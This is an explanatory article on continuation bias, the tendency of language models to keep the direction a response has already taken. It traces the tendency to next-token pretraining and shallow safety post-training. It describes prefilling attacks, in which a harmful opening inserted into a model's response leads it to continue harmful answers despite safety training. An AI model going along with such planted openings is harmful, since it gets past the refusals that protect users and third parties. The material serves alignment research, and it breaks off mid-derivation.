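# Why next-token pretraining makes a language model unlikely to reverse course once a response has started

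## How a language model writes a response, and how it is trained

Continuation bias is a language model's tendency to continue in the direction its response has already taken, when it would have gone another way without that start. Researchers have argued that this tendency comes from learning to write by predicting existing text, in which people seldom agree to a request and then abruptly refuse it. To judge that argument, a reader needs to know how a model produces a response and how training changes the probabilities involved.

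### One token at a time

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. Developers usually choose the list of tokens by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often, makes that pair a new token, and repeats. In a toy example from *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026), the string "abcababc" becomes "dcddc" when d replaces ab, and then "ede" when e replaces dc. On real English, the procedure produces a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens or more, in which most common words are single tokens and rarer strings are split into several. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, the name of a Chinese AI company, which splits into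 D, EEP, SEE and K.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which a model continues the words "So long and thanks for". With the vocabulary reduced to four words, the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A decoding program then picks one token and adds it to the end of the text, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text. This repeats until the program picks a special token that marks the end. The process is called autoregressive because each new token depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model has just produced.

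One way to pick the next token, called greedy decoding, is to always take the most probable one. This tends to produce dull, repetitive text, so most systems sample instead, drawing a token at random in proportion to its probability. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the draw favor the most probable tokens more strongly. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" in the example rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding.

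Jurafsky and Martin use the harmless question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" as an example. A model answering it might assign the following probabilities (the numbers are invented).

| Response so far | Next token | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | Charles | 0.90 |
| Charles | Darwin | 0.99 |
| Charles Darwin | . | 0.80 |
| Charles Darwin. | end marker | 0.95 |

The probability of the whole response is the product of the four numbers, about 0.68. This is the chain rule of probability. With *x* for the prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on for the tokens of the response, it reads

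$$p(y_1, \ldots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each factor is the conditional probability of a token given everything before it. The opening of a response is the tokens already in place when the model computes the next factor, regardless of who wrote them.

Now suppose that the first draw is "Alfred", which had a probability of 0.02. (Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at the idea of natural selection independently of Darwin.) The decoding program cannot delete it. "Alfred" is now part of the text from which the model computes every later probability, and "Russel" and "Wallace" have become very likely. The response can still end up correct, but only if a correction is added, as in "Alfred Russel Wallace... no, Charles Darwin." The model would have to give a fair probability to a word such as "no" at a point where a full stop would also do. A change of course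 within a response, or reversal, is therefore more text that has to be generated token by token, and at each token other continuations are possible.

A language model ordinarily only adds tokens to its response, but there are exceptions. Beam search, which Jurafsky and Martin mention as useful in machine translation, keeps several partial texts and can drop one. Diffusion language models work on a whole block of text at once and refine it in steps, though at the start of 2026 Baptista and colleagues judged that they did not yet outperform recent commercial left-to-right models. An application built around a model can also discard a response and request another.

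Writing from left to right does not by itself cause continuation bias. Kalai and colleagues point out that any probability distribution over whole texts implies a distribution over the next word after every beginning, and that human speakers also produce one word at a time. The chain rule holds for a model that constantly reverses course as well as for one that never does. The two models differ in their next-word probabilities, which come from training.

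### Pretraining

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, most of it from the web. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, up from 2 trillion for Llama 2. Nobody needs to label the text, because the right answer at each position is the token that comes next.

The measure of error, or loss, is easiest to see on a single sentence. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes "I really like chocolate". Give the model "I really like", look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate", and take the negative logarithm. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61, so the penalty grows steeply as the true next token becomes more of a surprise. Averaged over the *T* tokens of a text *w*, the loss of a model with weights θ is

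$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}).$$

Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The loss formula has no term for whether a text is true, kind or sensible. Baptista and colleagues show that, for a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those of the text it learns from.

During pretraining, the model always predicts from the text as its author wrote it. If the model would have guessed "cake" after "I really like" but the author wrote "chocolate", the training program uses "chocolate" when it moves on to the next position. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing. When the finished model writes a response, it predicts from tokens it has produced itself. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) describes pretraining and generation as complementary uses of the same model,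 with pretraining estimating the conditional probabilities and generation repeatedly sampling from them. The model therefore continues its own partial response using probabilities it learned from other people's writing.

This stage produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may well add three more, since exam papers list questions one after another.

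Pretraining remains the foundation, though later stages of training get more public attention. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the many other techniques in use mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. His post gave the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from those figures that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Newer models are therefore much better at predicting text, and any habits that come with predicting text still matter for them.

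### Post-training by imitation and by reward

Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn a base model into an assistant. In Raschka's summary, pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge.

One form of post-training is imitation, usually called supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect instructions and good responses, and train the model to predict the responses. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but the data set is far smaller and training starts from the pretrained weights.

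Some of the example responses are refusals, which decline to do what the user asked. In practice, refusals look much alike. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two small open models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

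The other form is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. These responses are called on-policy data because the model being trained produced them. The reward may come from a second network trained to imitate human preferences between pairs of responses. Jurafsky and Martin show such a pair for a user who asks how to embezzle money. The preferred response is a refusal that describes embezzling as a felony, while the rejected one starts with fake expense reports. In other cases the reward comes from a check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is right.

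A model that chases reward alone may find responses that score well because the scoring is faulty. To limit this, developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which is often the model as it stood after imitation training. Training then seeks the weights that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

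The first term is the average reward *r* over responses that the model writes, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift from the reference model. The exact solution reweights the reference model's probabilities according to the reward.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward model's score usually arrives once, at the end of a response, while the penalty applies to every token. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) names two successful recipes that omit the penalty, DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero. Both are used to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before their final answer. The penalty therefore cannot explain continuation bias in models trained with these recipes.

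### Measuring a shift: KL divergence and odds

The KL in the formula stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions *P* and *Q* over the same set of tokens,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

Suppose a response to some risky request can begin in only two ways, with "I" (as in "I cannot") or with "Sure". The base model gives each a probability of 0.5. After post-training, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of the new model from the old is then

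$$0.9 \log\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368.$$

If post-training had moved the two probabilities only to 0.52 and 0.48, the divergence would be about 0.0008, and if it had left them unchanged, the divergence would be zero. The divergence also depends on the order in which the models are compared, and the first case gives 0.511 when measured from the old model to the new. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the divergence between two models over whole responses is a sum of contributions from each token position. Researchers can therefore measure how far a post-trained model departs from its base model at each position.

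The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1 and a probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. Changes near the ends of the scale are easier to see in odds than in percentages. If a model's refusal rate falls from 99.9% to 99%, the drop is less than one percentage point, but the odds of a refusal fall about tenfold, from 999 to 1 down to 99 to 1.

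### The same request with a different opening

When Qi and colleagues gave the two post-trained models 330 harmful instructions and let them respond normally, Llama produced a harmful response to none of them and Gemma to 2.1%. They then had a version of GPT-3.5 with its safeguards removed write a harmful answer to each instruction. They started the model's response with the first few tokens of that answer, a technique known as prefilling, and let the model continue. As they lengthened the prefilled text, the share of harmful responses rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

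Both models had learned to decline such requests, and neither the request nor the weights had changed. They could still have written "I cannot help with this" after the prefilled words, but when the opening was long enough, they continued the harmful answer more than half the time.

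## The argument that text statistics discourage a change of course

An early explanation of this behaviour comes from *Jailbroken* (2023) by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt. They studied why users could still get GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the leading models, to answer requests that developers had trained them to refuse. Part of their answer was that developers train a single model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and that these goals can conflict. One such conflict arises just after a response has begun, when, they wrote, the pretraining objective "heavily favors continuing over an abrupt reversal", because a refusal rarely follows such a beginning in pretraining text. When they compared openings, the content mattered for GPT-4 but not for Claude v1.3, which refused in every case.

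Wei and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis and described their support for it as indirect. OpenAI and Anthropic kept the weights and training data of these models private, so the researchers could only look at outputs. They could not tell from outputs alone how often text in the training data reverses course, or how a model behaved before post-training.

The pretraining objective cannot penalize anything in a live response, because pretraining is over by the time anyone uses the model. The argument therefore has to be about the probabilities that pretraining left in the weights.

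### The argument in three premises

1. In existing text, a passage that starts to comply with a request rarely turns into a refusal.
2. Learning to predict the next token turns that rarity into a low probability of refusing after a compliant start.
3. Post-training does not raise that probability enough.

Therefore a response that has started to comply will tend to continue, even where the model would have refused had it not started.

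The first premise is about the pretraining text, the second is about what a model learns from that text, and the third is about what developers do after pretraining. Someone could accept the first two premises and still blame post-training for not correcting what the model learned.

Reversals are supposedly rare in text because people usually decide whether to help before they start writing, and delete the draft if they change their minds. In finished text, "Sure" is therefore good evidence that the writer means to help. It may not be good evidence in a model's response, because the model may have sampled "Sure" even though it was unlikely, or someone else may have inserted it. Even so, the most likely continuation is what a person who meant "Sure" would have written.

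As for learning, if two in every thousand texts that start to comply went on to refuse, a model that matched its training text perfectly would do the same in about two of every thousand responses. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, gave a related tendency a formal definition. A base model has "autoregressive consistency" on a set of texts if, for every text *x* in the set and every ε > 0, there is a position *t*<sub>c</sub> such that at all later positions *t*

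$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t) > 1 - \varepsilon.$$

Under this definition, the model becomes almost certain of each next token once it is far enough into any of the texts. This is not possible in ordinary prose, because most sentences could continue in several ways, and Lyu and colleagues treat the definition as an idealization. They measured two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on refusals and on harmful answers. In both kinds of text, the average probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at what they describe as around 0.5.

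A model can predict the next token confidently and still be likely to reverse course. Suppose it gives the actual next token a probability of 0.5. If the other half is spread over synonyms, the model would almost never reverse, but if most of it is on "However", the model would reverse often. Continuation bias depends on how this remaining probability is divided, which can't be determined from the average probability of the actual token.

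The premise about post-training is the most open to dispute, because developers do post-training to change the behavior that pretraining produces. Wei and colleagues noted that the training objective of InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, included a reward for predicting pretraining text as well as the usual penalty for drifting from the base model. Even safety training therefore involved a tradeoff between safety and text prediction. This cannot be the whole reason that pretraining's effects persist, because some later recipes drop the drift penalty. Another possible reason is that post-training seldom has a model continue a response that started badly.

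### What continuation bias is not

Other faults can produce responses that look like continuation bias, and some simple arithmetic helps to tell them apart.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked a model for the answer to 1 + 1 and began the model's response with the sentence "The answer is 3." The model ended its response there. When Tsui moved the same sentence into the user's message, the model corrected the answer to 2, so it clearly had the knowledge to object. Tsui repeated the comparison on 14 open non-reasoning models and included harder problems. On average, the models reached the right answer only about a third as often when the mistake was in their own response as when it was in the user's message. Tsui planted these mistakes, so the figure does not show how often models leave their own mistakes uncorrected in everyday use.

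Lack of knowledge and continuation bias can also cause errors in the same response. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It is, but GPT-4 answered that it was not, and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9685.) The initial wrong answer may well come from a lack of knowledge, since Zhang and colleagues argue that a model cannot reliably settle such a question in the single step it takes to produce "Yes" or "No". But lack of knowledge does not explain the false multiplication, because GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677 when asked separately. It produced the multiplication only after giving an answer that required one.

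This is also how continuation bias differs from errors that accumulate by chance. In the usual version of that worry, which Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, set out, each token has a small chance of being wrong. With a 1% chance per token, the probability of at least one error in 200 tokens is

$$1 - 0.99^{200},$$

which is over 86%. The calculation ends with the first error. Continuation bias concerns what comes after it, and in particular whether one wrong token makes further errors in the same direction more likely. GPT-4's multiplication was not a random slip, because it was just the sort of claim that would justify the answer already given.

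Errors do not necessarily accumulate. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that a language model given openings of shuffled or random words went on to produce text of reasonable quality. This is evidence against the accumulation of errors but not against continuation bias, because a model can recover its fluency without retracting anything.

Verbatim repetition is a separate effect, in which repeated text becomes more likely to be repeated again. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. According to *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), the effect is stronger for sentences that were more probable to begin with. It can occur even with a word that doesn't fit the conversation. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports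 that the more often researchers inserted "purple" into the context of two speech models, the more often the models said it again. Repetition of this kind cannot explain GPT-4's answer about 9677, because neither 13 nor 745 had appeared before.

The last behavior that can be mistaken for reluctance to reverse course is sycophancy, or agreement with the user. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5. A model is sycophantic if it repeats the 5 when it would otherwise answer 6. This pressure comes from the user's message, so it can act before the model starts its response. In Tsui's comparison, sycophancy would have made the models more likely to accept the user's mistake than their own, but they corrected the user's mistake more often.

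The two tendencies can work in opposite directions in one experiment. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, gave it advice that supposedly came from another model, and let it answer again. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible, and in 32.5% when that answer was hidden. Contrary advice made it more inclined to change. With the first answer hidden, such advice shifted Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

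Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether the model was just copying its earlier answer. In an easy task, picking the even number out of two, they sometimes replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its own visible answers only 8.8% of the time, so it was not copying whatever it saw. When they attributed the visible answer in the latitude task to a different model, the tendency to stick with it disappeared. Text statistics could explain this, since writers probably stand by their own statements more than by other people's, but other explanations are possible. The model also gave its second answer in a new turn of the conversation, so the experiment measures something close to continuation bias but not exactly the same.

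### What the argument predicts

If the three premises hold, several things should follow that researchers can check.

- Refusals should persist as compliance does. Text that opens with "I'm afraid I can't help" seldom turns into help, and Qi and colleagues describe carrying on with a refusal as a natural pattern that a model should already learn in pretraining. The two need not be equally persistent, because people who refuse often go on to offer something else. But if only compliance persisted, the cause would more likely lie in safety training.
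- Base models should show the bias. The premises about pretraining describe a tendency that exists before any post-training, so a base model whose course did not depend on its opening would be strong evidence against the argument.
- The bias should appear outside refusals, since predicting text involves no special treatment of harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues gave much the same explanation for false answers such as the one about 9677, suggesting that models learn to produce continuations consistent with what came before.
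- Adding reversals to the training data should weaken it. Zhang and colleagues proposed training on examples that give a wrong solution, then a phrase such as "Sorry, that was incorrect", then the right solution. Success with such examples in post-training would also suit those who blame post-training, so changing the pretraining data is the stricter test.

### Rival explanations

The main rival explanation is that post-training causes the problem. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example responses have no natural reason to write one that begins to comply with a request and then refuses it. Reinforcement learning rarely teaches this reversal either, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it is hardly ever penalized for what it would write after one. The result is shallow alignment, in which post-training mainly changes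 the first few tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise traces the problem to a training signal that is strong at early positions and decays at later ones. Tsui also attributes uncorrected mistakes to post-training data, because the usual example responses contain almost no corrections.

Taken far enough, the shallow post-training view doesn't need continuation bias at all. Qi and colleagues found that the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses to 68.6% of their instructions with no opening supplied. A harmful opening might therefore only move the post-trained model past the few tokens that post-training had changed. After that, it would behave like the base model, which would mostly have complied anyway. Experiments on the base model can distinguish the two explanations. Supplying a harmful opening should change the outcome if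 text statistics are responsible, but should make little difference if shallow post-training is the full explanation.

The two explanations may also be connected. Lyu and colleagues argue that once a refusal has begun, a base model already predicts the rest of it fairly well, so it learns little at later positions from training on refusals. If so, post-training is shallow partly because of the tendency to continue, and the rival explanation supports the premise that post-training does not change the model enough.

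Alternatively, the model may not recognize the problem in time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. A review of the paper describes a request whose dangerous subject was not apparent at first. The model registered the subject only after writing the key word, and a tendency to finish the sentence grammatically then delayed the refusal. Late recognition explains why the model began to answer, but the delay afterwards looks more like continuation bias.

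Late recognition is a less convincing explanation for why a model continues a harmful answer when the request is plainly harmful from the start. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signals of harm persist throughout a response and strengthen as it gets longer, although they show up clearly only at the special tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) found that small open models continued harmful answers even though they had registered the requests as harmful, and that the opening of an answer had the same effect on a base model.

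Finally, models may fail to correct themselves because they write from left to right. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) asks why "generating a token" should "suppress the ability to detect its error". But reasoning models also write this way, and Tsui found that they show little or no gap between correcting mistakes planted in their own output and correcting the user's. The difference between reasoning models and the others must then come from training.

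Bachmann and Nagarajan reached a similar conclusion using a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model has to write down the one that reaches a given goal. The training answers never turn back, and during training the model always sees the correct earlier steps. It can therefore learn to predict each later step by looking up which point comes next on the path, without learning how to choose the right path at the start. When the model writes its own answer, it has little basis for choosing the first step, and then follows whichever path it has begun.

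## How often written text reverses itself

The first premise, that text which starts to comply rarely turns into a refusal, can hold even if refusals in general are common. What must be rare is a refusal by a writer who has already started to help, which is a conditional frequency:

$$P(\text{refuses later} \mid \text{starts to comply}) = \frac{\text{replies that start to comply and then refuse}}{\text{all replies that start to comply}}.$$

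The table shows the difference with two invented corpora, each made up of 100,000 replies to requests.

| Invented corpus | How the reply starts | Ends in help | Ends in refusal | Share ending in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Complying | 69,860 | 140 | 0.2% |
| A | Refusing | 1,500 | 28,500 | 95% |
| B | Complying | 98,901 | 999 | 1% |
| B | Refusing | 0 | 100 | 100% |

Over a quarter of the replies in corpus A end in refusal, compared with about 1% in corpus B. Yet writers who have started to comply switch to refusing five times as often in corpus B as in corpus A. A model that matched corpus A would refuse often, but almost always from its first words.

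The reversal also has to come from the same writer. If one forum user posts dangerous instructions and another objects, the page changes course, but a username or a new heading comes before the objection. A model can learn to expect disagreement after such a marker without learning to expect it in the middle of a reply. An assistant's response has only one speaker, so an objection within it would have to come without that cue.

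### What writers delete

People change course while they write, but they can remove the evidence. *Behavioral Differences Between Retyping, Drafting, and Editing*, published by the testing organization ETS, compared keystroke logs from people who copied an article, drafted an essay and later edited it. The paper reports a lot of backspacing during drafting, which it attributes to false starts and revision of whole sentences.

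Tian, Crossley and Van Waes (2025) released *The KLiCKe Corpus*, which logs every keystroke behind 4,992 argumentative essays by adults in the United States. The writers had half an hour and made about 3,365 keystrokes each on average. Tian and colleagues suggest that many deletions only fix spelling or grammar, and that writers more often change the content by inserting text into what they have already written. Insertions, like deletions, hide a change of course from readers, who can't tell from the finished essay that a sentence was added later.

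A model trained on logs like these could learn from the false starts as well as the finished essays. But the whole collection contains only about 17 million keystrokes, while pretraining uses trillions of tokens.

People write online chat quickly, with someone waiting, but they can still revise a message before sending it. In a thesis on Facebook chat, Meredith (2014) found that people corrected themselves while composing a message for much the same reasons as speakers do, but the software let them hide these repairs from the recipient. The repairs that recipients did see tended to be corrections. Drawing on the same research, Meredith and Stokoe (2014) argue in *Repair* that online chat is an adaptation of spoken conversation, and that researchers have been too quick to assume the two differ. If so, reversals are scarce in text more because people can delete them before anyone reads them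 than because people think differently when they type.

### What speakers cannot delete

Speakers can't erase what they have said, so recordings of speech give some idea of what editing removes from text. Shriberg (2001), in *To 'errrr' is human*, counted disfluencies, which include pauses filled with "uh", repeated words, false starts and corrections. American telephone conversations had about 6 per 100 words. When people spoke to a computer to plan air travel, the rate was about 0.8 per 100 words, partly because they could work out what to say before pressing a button to record it. Filled pauses, repetitions and false starts accounted for nearly all of the difference. Time to plan seems to prevent some false starts, even when the speaker cannot erase anything.

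Most disfluencies are not reversals in the sense that matters here. Someone who says "uh" and goes on with the sentence has not changed course. Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, sorted repairs by what they changed, using recordings of 53 Dutch speakers who described patterns of colored dots. The speakers made 959 repairs in 2,809 descriptions:

| What the speaker did | Repairs | Share |
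|---|---|---|
| Corrected an error | 399 | 42% |
| Made correct wording clearer or more fitting | 290 | 30% |
| Hesitated or repeated words without changing them | 236 | 25% |
| Dropped the message for a different one | 10 | 1% |
| Could not be classified | 24 | 2.5% |

A typical spoken correction was "Straight on red, or sorry, straight on black". Levelt estimated that speakers repair roughly half of their errors. The share of errors that get corrected is the relevant rate for retracting wrong answers, and in speech it is substantial. It should be much lower in edited text, because a writer who notices a mistake normally replaces it instead of leaving both versions on the page.

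Speakers dropped the message altogether much less often, in about one of every 280 descriptions. Even those cases were mostly very different from refusals. In Levelt's example, the speaker decided to describe another part of the pattern first. The task also gave nobody a reason to stop helping, so the figure doesn't estimate how often people withdraw an offer of help. But it suggests that people can correct words and abandon plans at very different rates, which is a reason not to assume that retracted answers and late refusals are equally rare.

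Speakers, too, sometimes retract a statement only when prompted. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, found that people correct themselves far more often than others correct them, usually within the same turn. But in one of their transcripts, someone asks whether Al is there today, and a man named Dan answers, "Yeah." Dan says, "Well he was," only after two seconds of silence and another man's question, "He is?" Training on this exchange would make a model more likely to predict a retraction after a doubtful question, but not straight after "Yeah".

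Words that announce a reversal are also fairly uncommon in speech. *Speech Repairs, Intonational Boundaries and Discourse Markers* lists the words speakers used when interrupting themselves in the Trains corpus of spoken dialogues. "Um" occurred 303 times and "uh" 261 times, compared with 31 for "no" and 10 each for "wait" and "actually". Raw transcripts would therefore add many hesitations but fewer open corrections to a model's training data. Transcripts prepared for readers often leave out both.

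### Direct counts

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from mathematics. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) examined 200,000 random documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web text used in pretraining. A language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, searched them for several habits of good problem solvers, including backtracking and verification. Backtracking meant explicitly revising an approach on finding an error, as in "This approach won't work because...", and verification meant checking intermediate results. Both were infrequent, and the paper concluded that standard pretraining gives models little exposure to them.

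This supports the idea that finished text leaves out reversals. People who solve hard problems often try approaches that fail, but their web pages seldom include the failures. However, Gandhi and colleagues measured the average number of reversals per document, not how often writers turned back after a wrong step. The average could be low because visible mistakes are rare, leaving little to retract, or because mistakes are common but stay uncorrected. A model trained on either kind of text would see few corrections, but only the second kind would give it many examples of carrying on after a mistake.

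Counting phrases is an alternative, but it also produces errors. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) searched the output of base models for 15 terms such as "recheck", "reconsider" and "think again". It kept the list short to reduce false matches, then used a stronger language model to find self-reflection that the keywords missed. That model mislabelled at least one ordinary response as self-reflection. A count of "wait, actually" in a large corpus would have the same problems, and would also include quoted speech and people correcting one another.

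There seems to be no published count of how often text opens affirmatively and then refuses. For refusals, the first premise is therefore inferred from how people write and edit. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't give a rate, and a rate of 1 in 100 would have very different consequences from a rate of 1 in 100,000.

Such a count is feasible for openly available corpora. A researcher could sample replies that start to comply with a request, exclude changes of speaker, and read on to see how many end in refusal. If 3,000 randomly chosen replies contained no reversal, the true rate would probably be below 0.1%, because at that rate a sample of this size would contain at least one reversal about 95% of the time:

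$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.95.$$

The sample would need to include many requests that people have reason to refuse. Replies to recipe requests would give a reassuringly low figure, but it would be a poor estimate for dangerous requests.

### Text that does turn around

A good deal of writing contains visible reversals. In novels, a character may agree to something and back out a few lines later. Forum users post an answer and add a correction underneath when someone finds a mistake, and interviewers press politicians until they withdraw what they said. Pretraining corpora contain all of these, so language models are trained on some reversals.

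Much of the reversal in written text involves a change of speaker, or at least an interruption from another person. When a single writer reverses direction, the reversal is often planned. Tian and colleagues, for instance, told their essay writers that a good argument includes counterarguments and rebuttals. An essay may therefore spend a paragraph on a view that its writer planned all along to reject. The writer usually introduces that view with something like "Some people believe", so the reader knows early on that a "However" is coming.

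Fiction is a harder case because a character's change of mind may come as a surprise. It probably supplies some of the best examples of a speaker agreeing and then refusing, with only a few words of narration in between. How much these examples affect an assistant's responses depends on how much of what a model learns from stories carries over to conversations with users, which can't be determined from the frequency of reversals alone.

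### Refusals by base models

Base models also refuse some requests, which may seem to count against the premise. In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful instructions to three small base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models began 48% of their responses with a common refusal phrase, compared with 90% for the chat models built on them.

Critics objected that some of these were not base models in the traditional sense. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe text. Alibaba put instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models into the pretraining data of Qwen2, and may have done something similar for its predecessor, Qwen 1.5. Web pages collected after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 also contain refusals written by chatbots. Any of these could have led the models to refuse requests even before post-training.

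ChatGPT output in the training data cannot fully explain these refusals, because LLaMA 1 7B also refused about half of the requests, and its training data predates ChatGPT. Its refusals were short and blunt, and some were claims that it did not understand the request or could not carry it out. Pythia 12B, an older model with openly documented training data, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only labels for a user and an assistant. When the prompt also described the assistant as helpful and polite, Pythia refused all of them, though often by claiming to be incapable. People say "Sorry, I can't help with that" for many reasons unrelated to safety, and a model may have learned the phrase from any of those uses.

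The researchers scored each response by checking whether it started with a refusal phrase. This matters for the first premise because their results cover only refusals from the outset, like the 28,500 in corpus A, and don't show how often a base model refuses after it has begun to comply. A base model could refuse half of all harmful requests and still almost never refuse once it has started a response with "Sure".

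### AI-written text in newer training data

The premise that written text rarely reverses itself was easier to defend when people wrote nearly all pretraining text. AI models now write part of it, and how often their text reverses itself depends on what kind of text it is.

Ordinary chatbot answers probably strengthen the premise that written text rarely reverses itself. When chatbots refuse, they mostly do so in their first few words, so their refusals add few reversals. Adding 10,000 of these early refusals to corpus A would raise the share of replies ending in refusal from 28.6% to 35.1%, but the share of compliant openings that turn into refusals would stay at 0.2%. Adding chatbot answers that comply from start to finish would lower that 0.2%.

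Reasoning traces, the written-out working of reasoning models, could have the opposite effect. They often contain "wait", a word people use to signal reflection or correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to factual errors in users' messages, found the word in over 95% of traces from Qwen 3.5 models, compared with 17.6% for Mistral Small 4, 5.9% for Gemma 4 E4B and 2.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of apparent reversals a developer adds by training on traces would therefore depend heavily on which model wrote them.

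Many of these are not reversals of the model's own course. The Qwen models used their traces to question what the user had said, and a trace can contain "wait" without retracting anything. Still, relatively few real reversals would be enough to change the conditional frequency, because it starts so low. If 500 traces that start to comply and then refuse were added to corpus A, they would make up only 0.5% of the enlarged corpus, but the share of compliant openings that turn into refusals would rise from 0.2% to 0.9%.

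Recent base models appear to differ in how often they check and revise their work. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found phrases such as "check again" and "double-check" most often in the Qwen2.5 family. Gandhi and colleagues compared base models on Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. Qwen-2.5-3B backtracked and checked its work much more than Llama-3.2-3B did. Size does not explain the gap, since backtracking remained limited even in Llama-3.1-70B, which has over 20 times as many weights as the Qwen model. Different pretraining data is a likely cause, but the two families also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

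These differences concern mathematics, where backtracking helps to reach the right answer. They do not show that newer data contains more refusals after compliant openings. Final answers from reasoning models may not add many such refusals either, because the model does much of its reconsidering in the reasoning trace, and people who post its work online often copy only the answer.

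## How next-token training turns rare reversals into low probabilities

If the first premise is right and late refusals are rare in text, a model trained to predict that text should give them a low probability. This second premise follows from the loss formula for an ideal model. Real models are imperfect, and they also have to continue openings that never appeared in their training text.

### Why the loss favors matching the text

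Take a beginning that occurs many times in the training text, and let *q*(*v*) be the share of those occurrences in which the next token is *v*. If the model gives *v* the probability *p*(*v*), its average loss at that point is

$$-\sum_v q(v)\log p(v) = -\sum_v q(v)\log q(v) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The first term on the right depends only on the text, so training can lower the loss only by reducing the KL divergence. That divergence cannot fall below zero. Because log *x* is at most *x* − 1,

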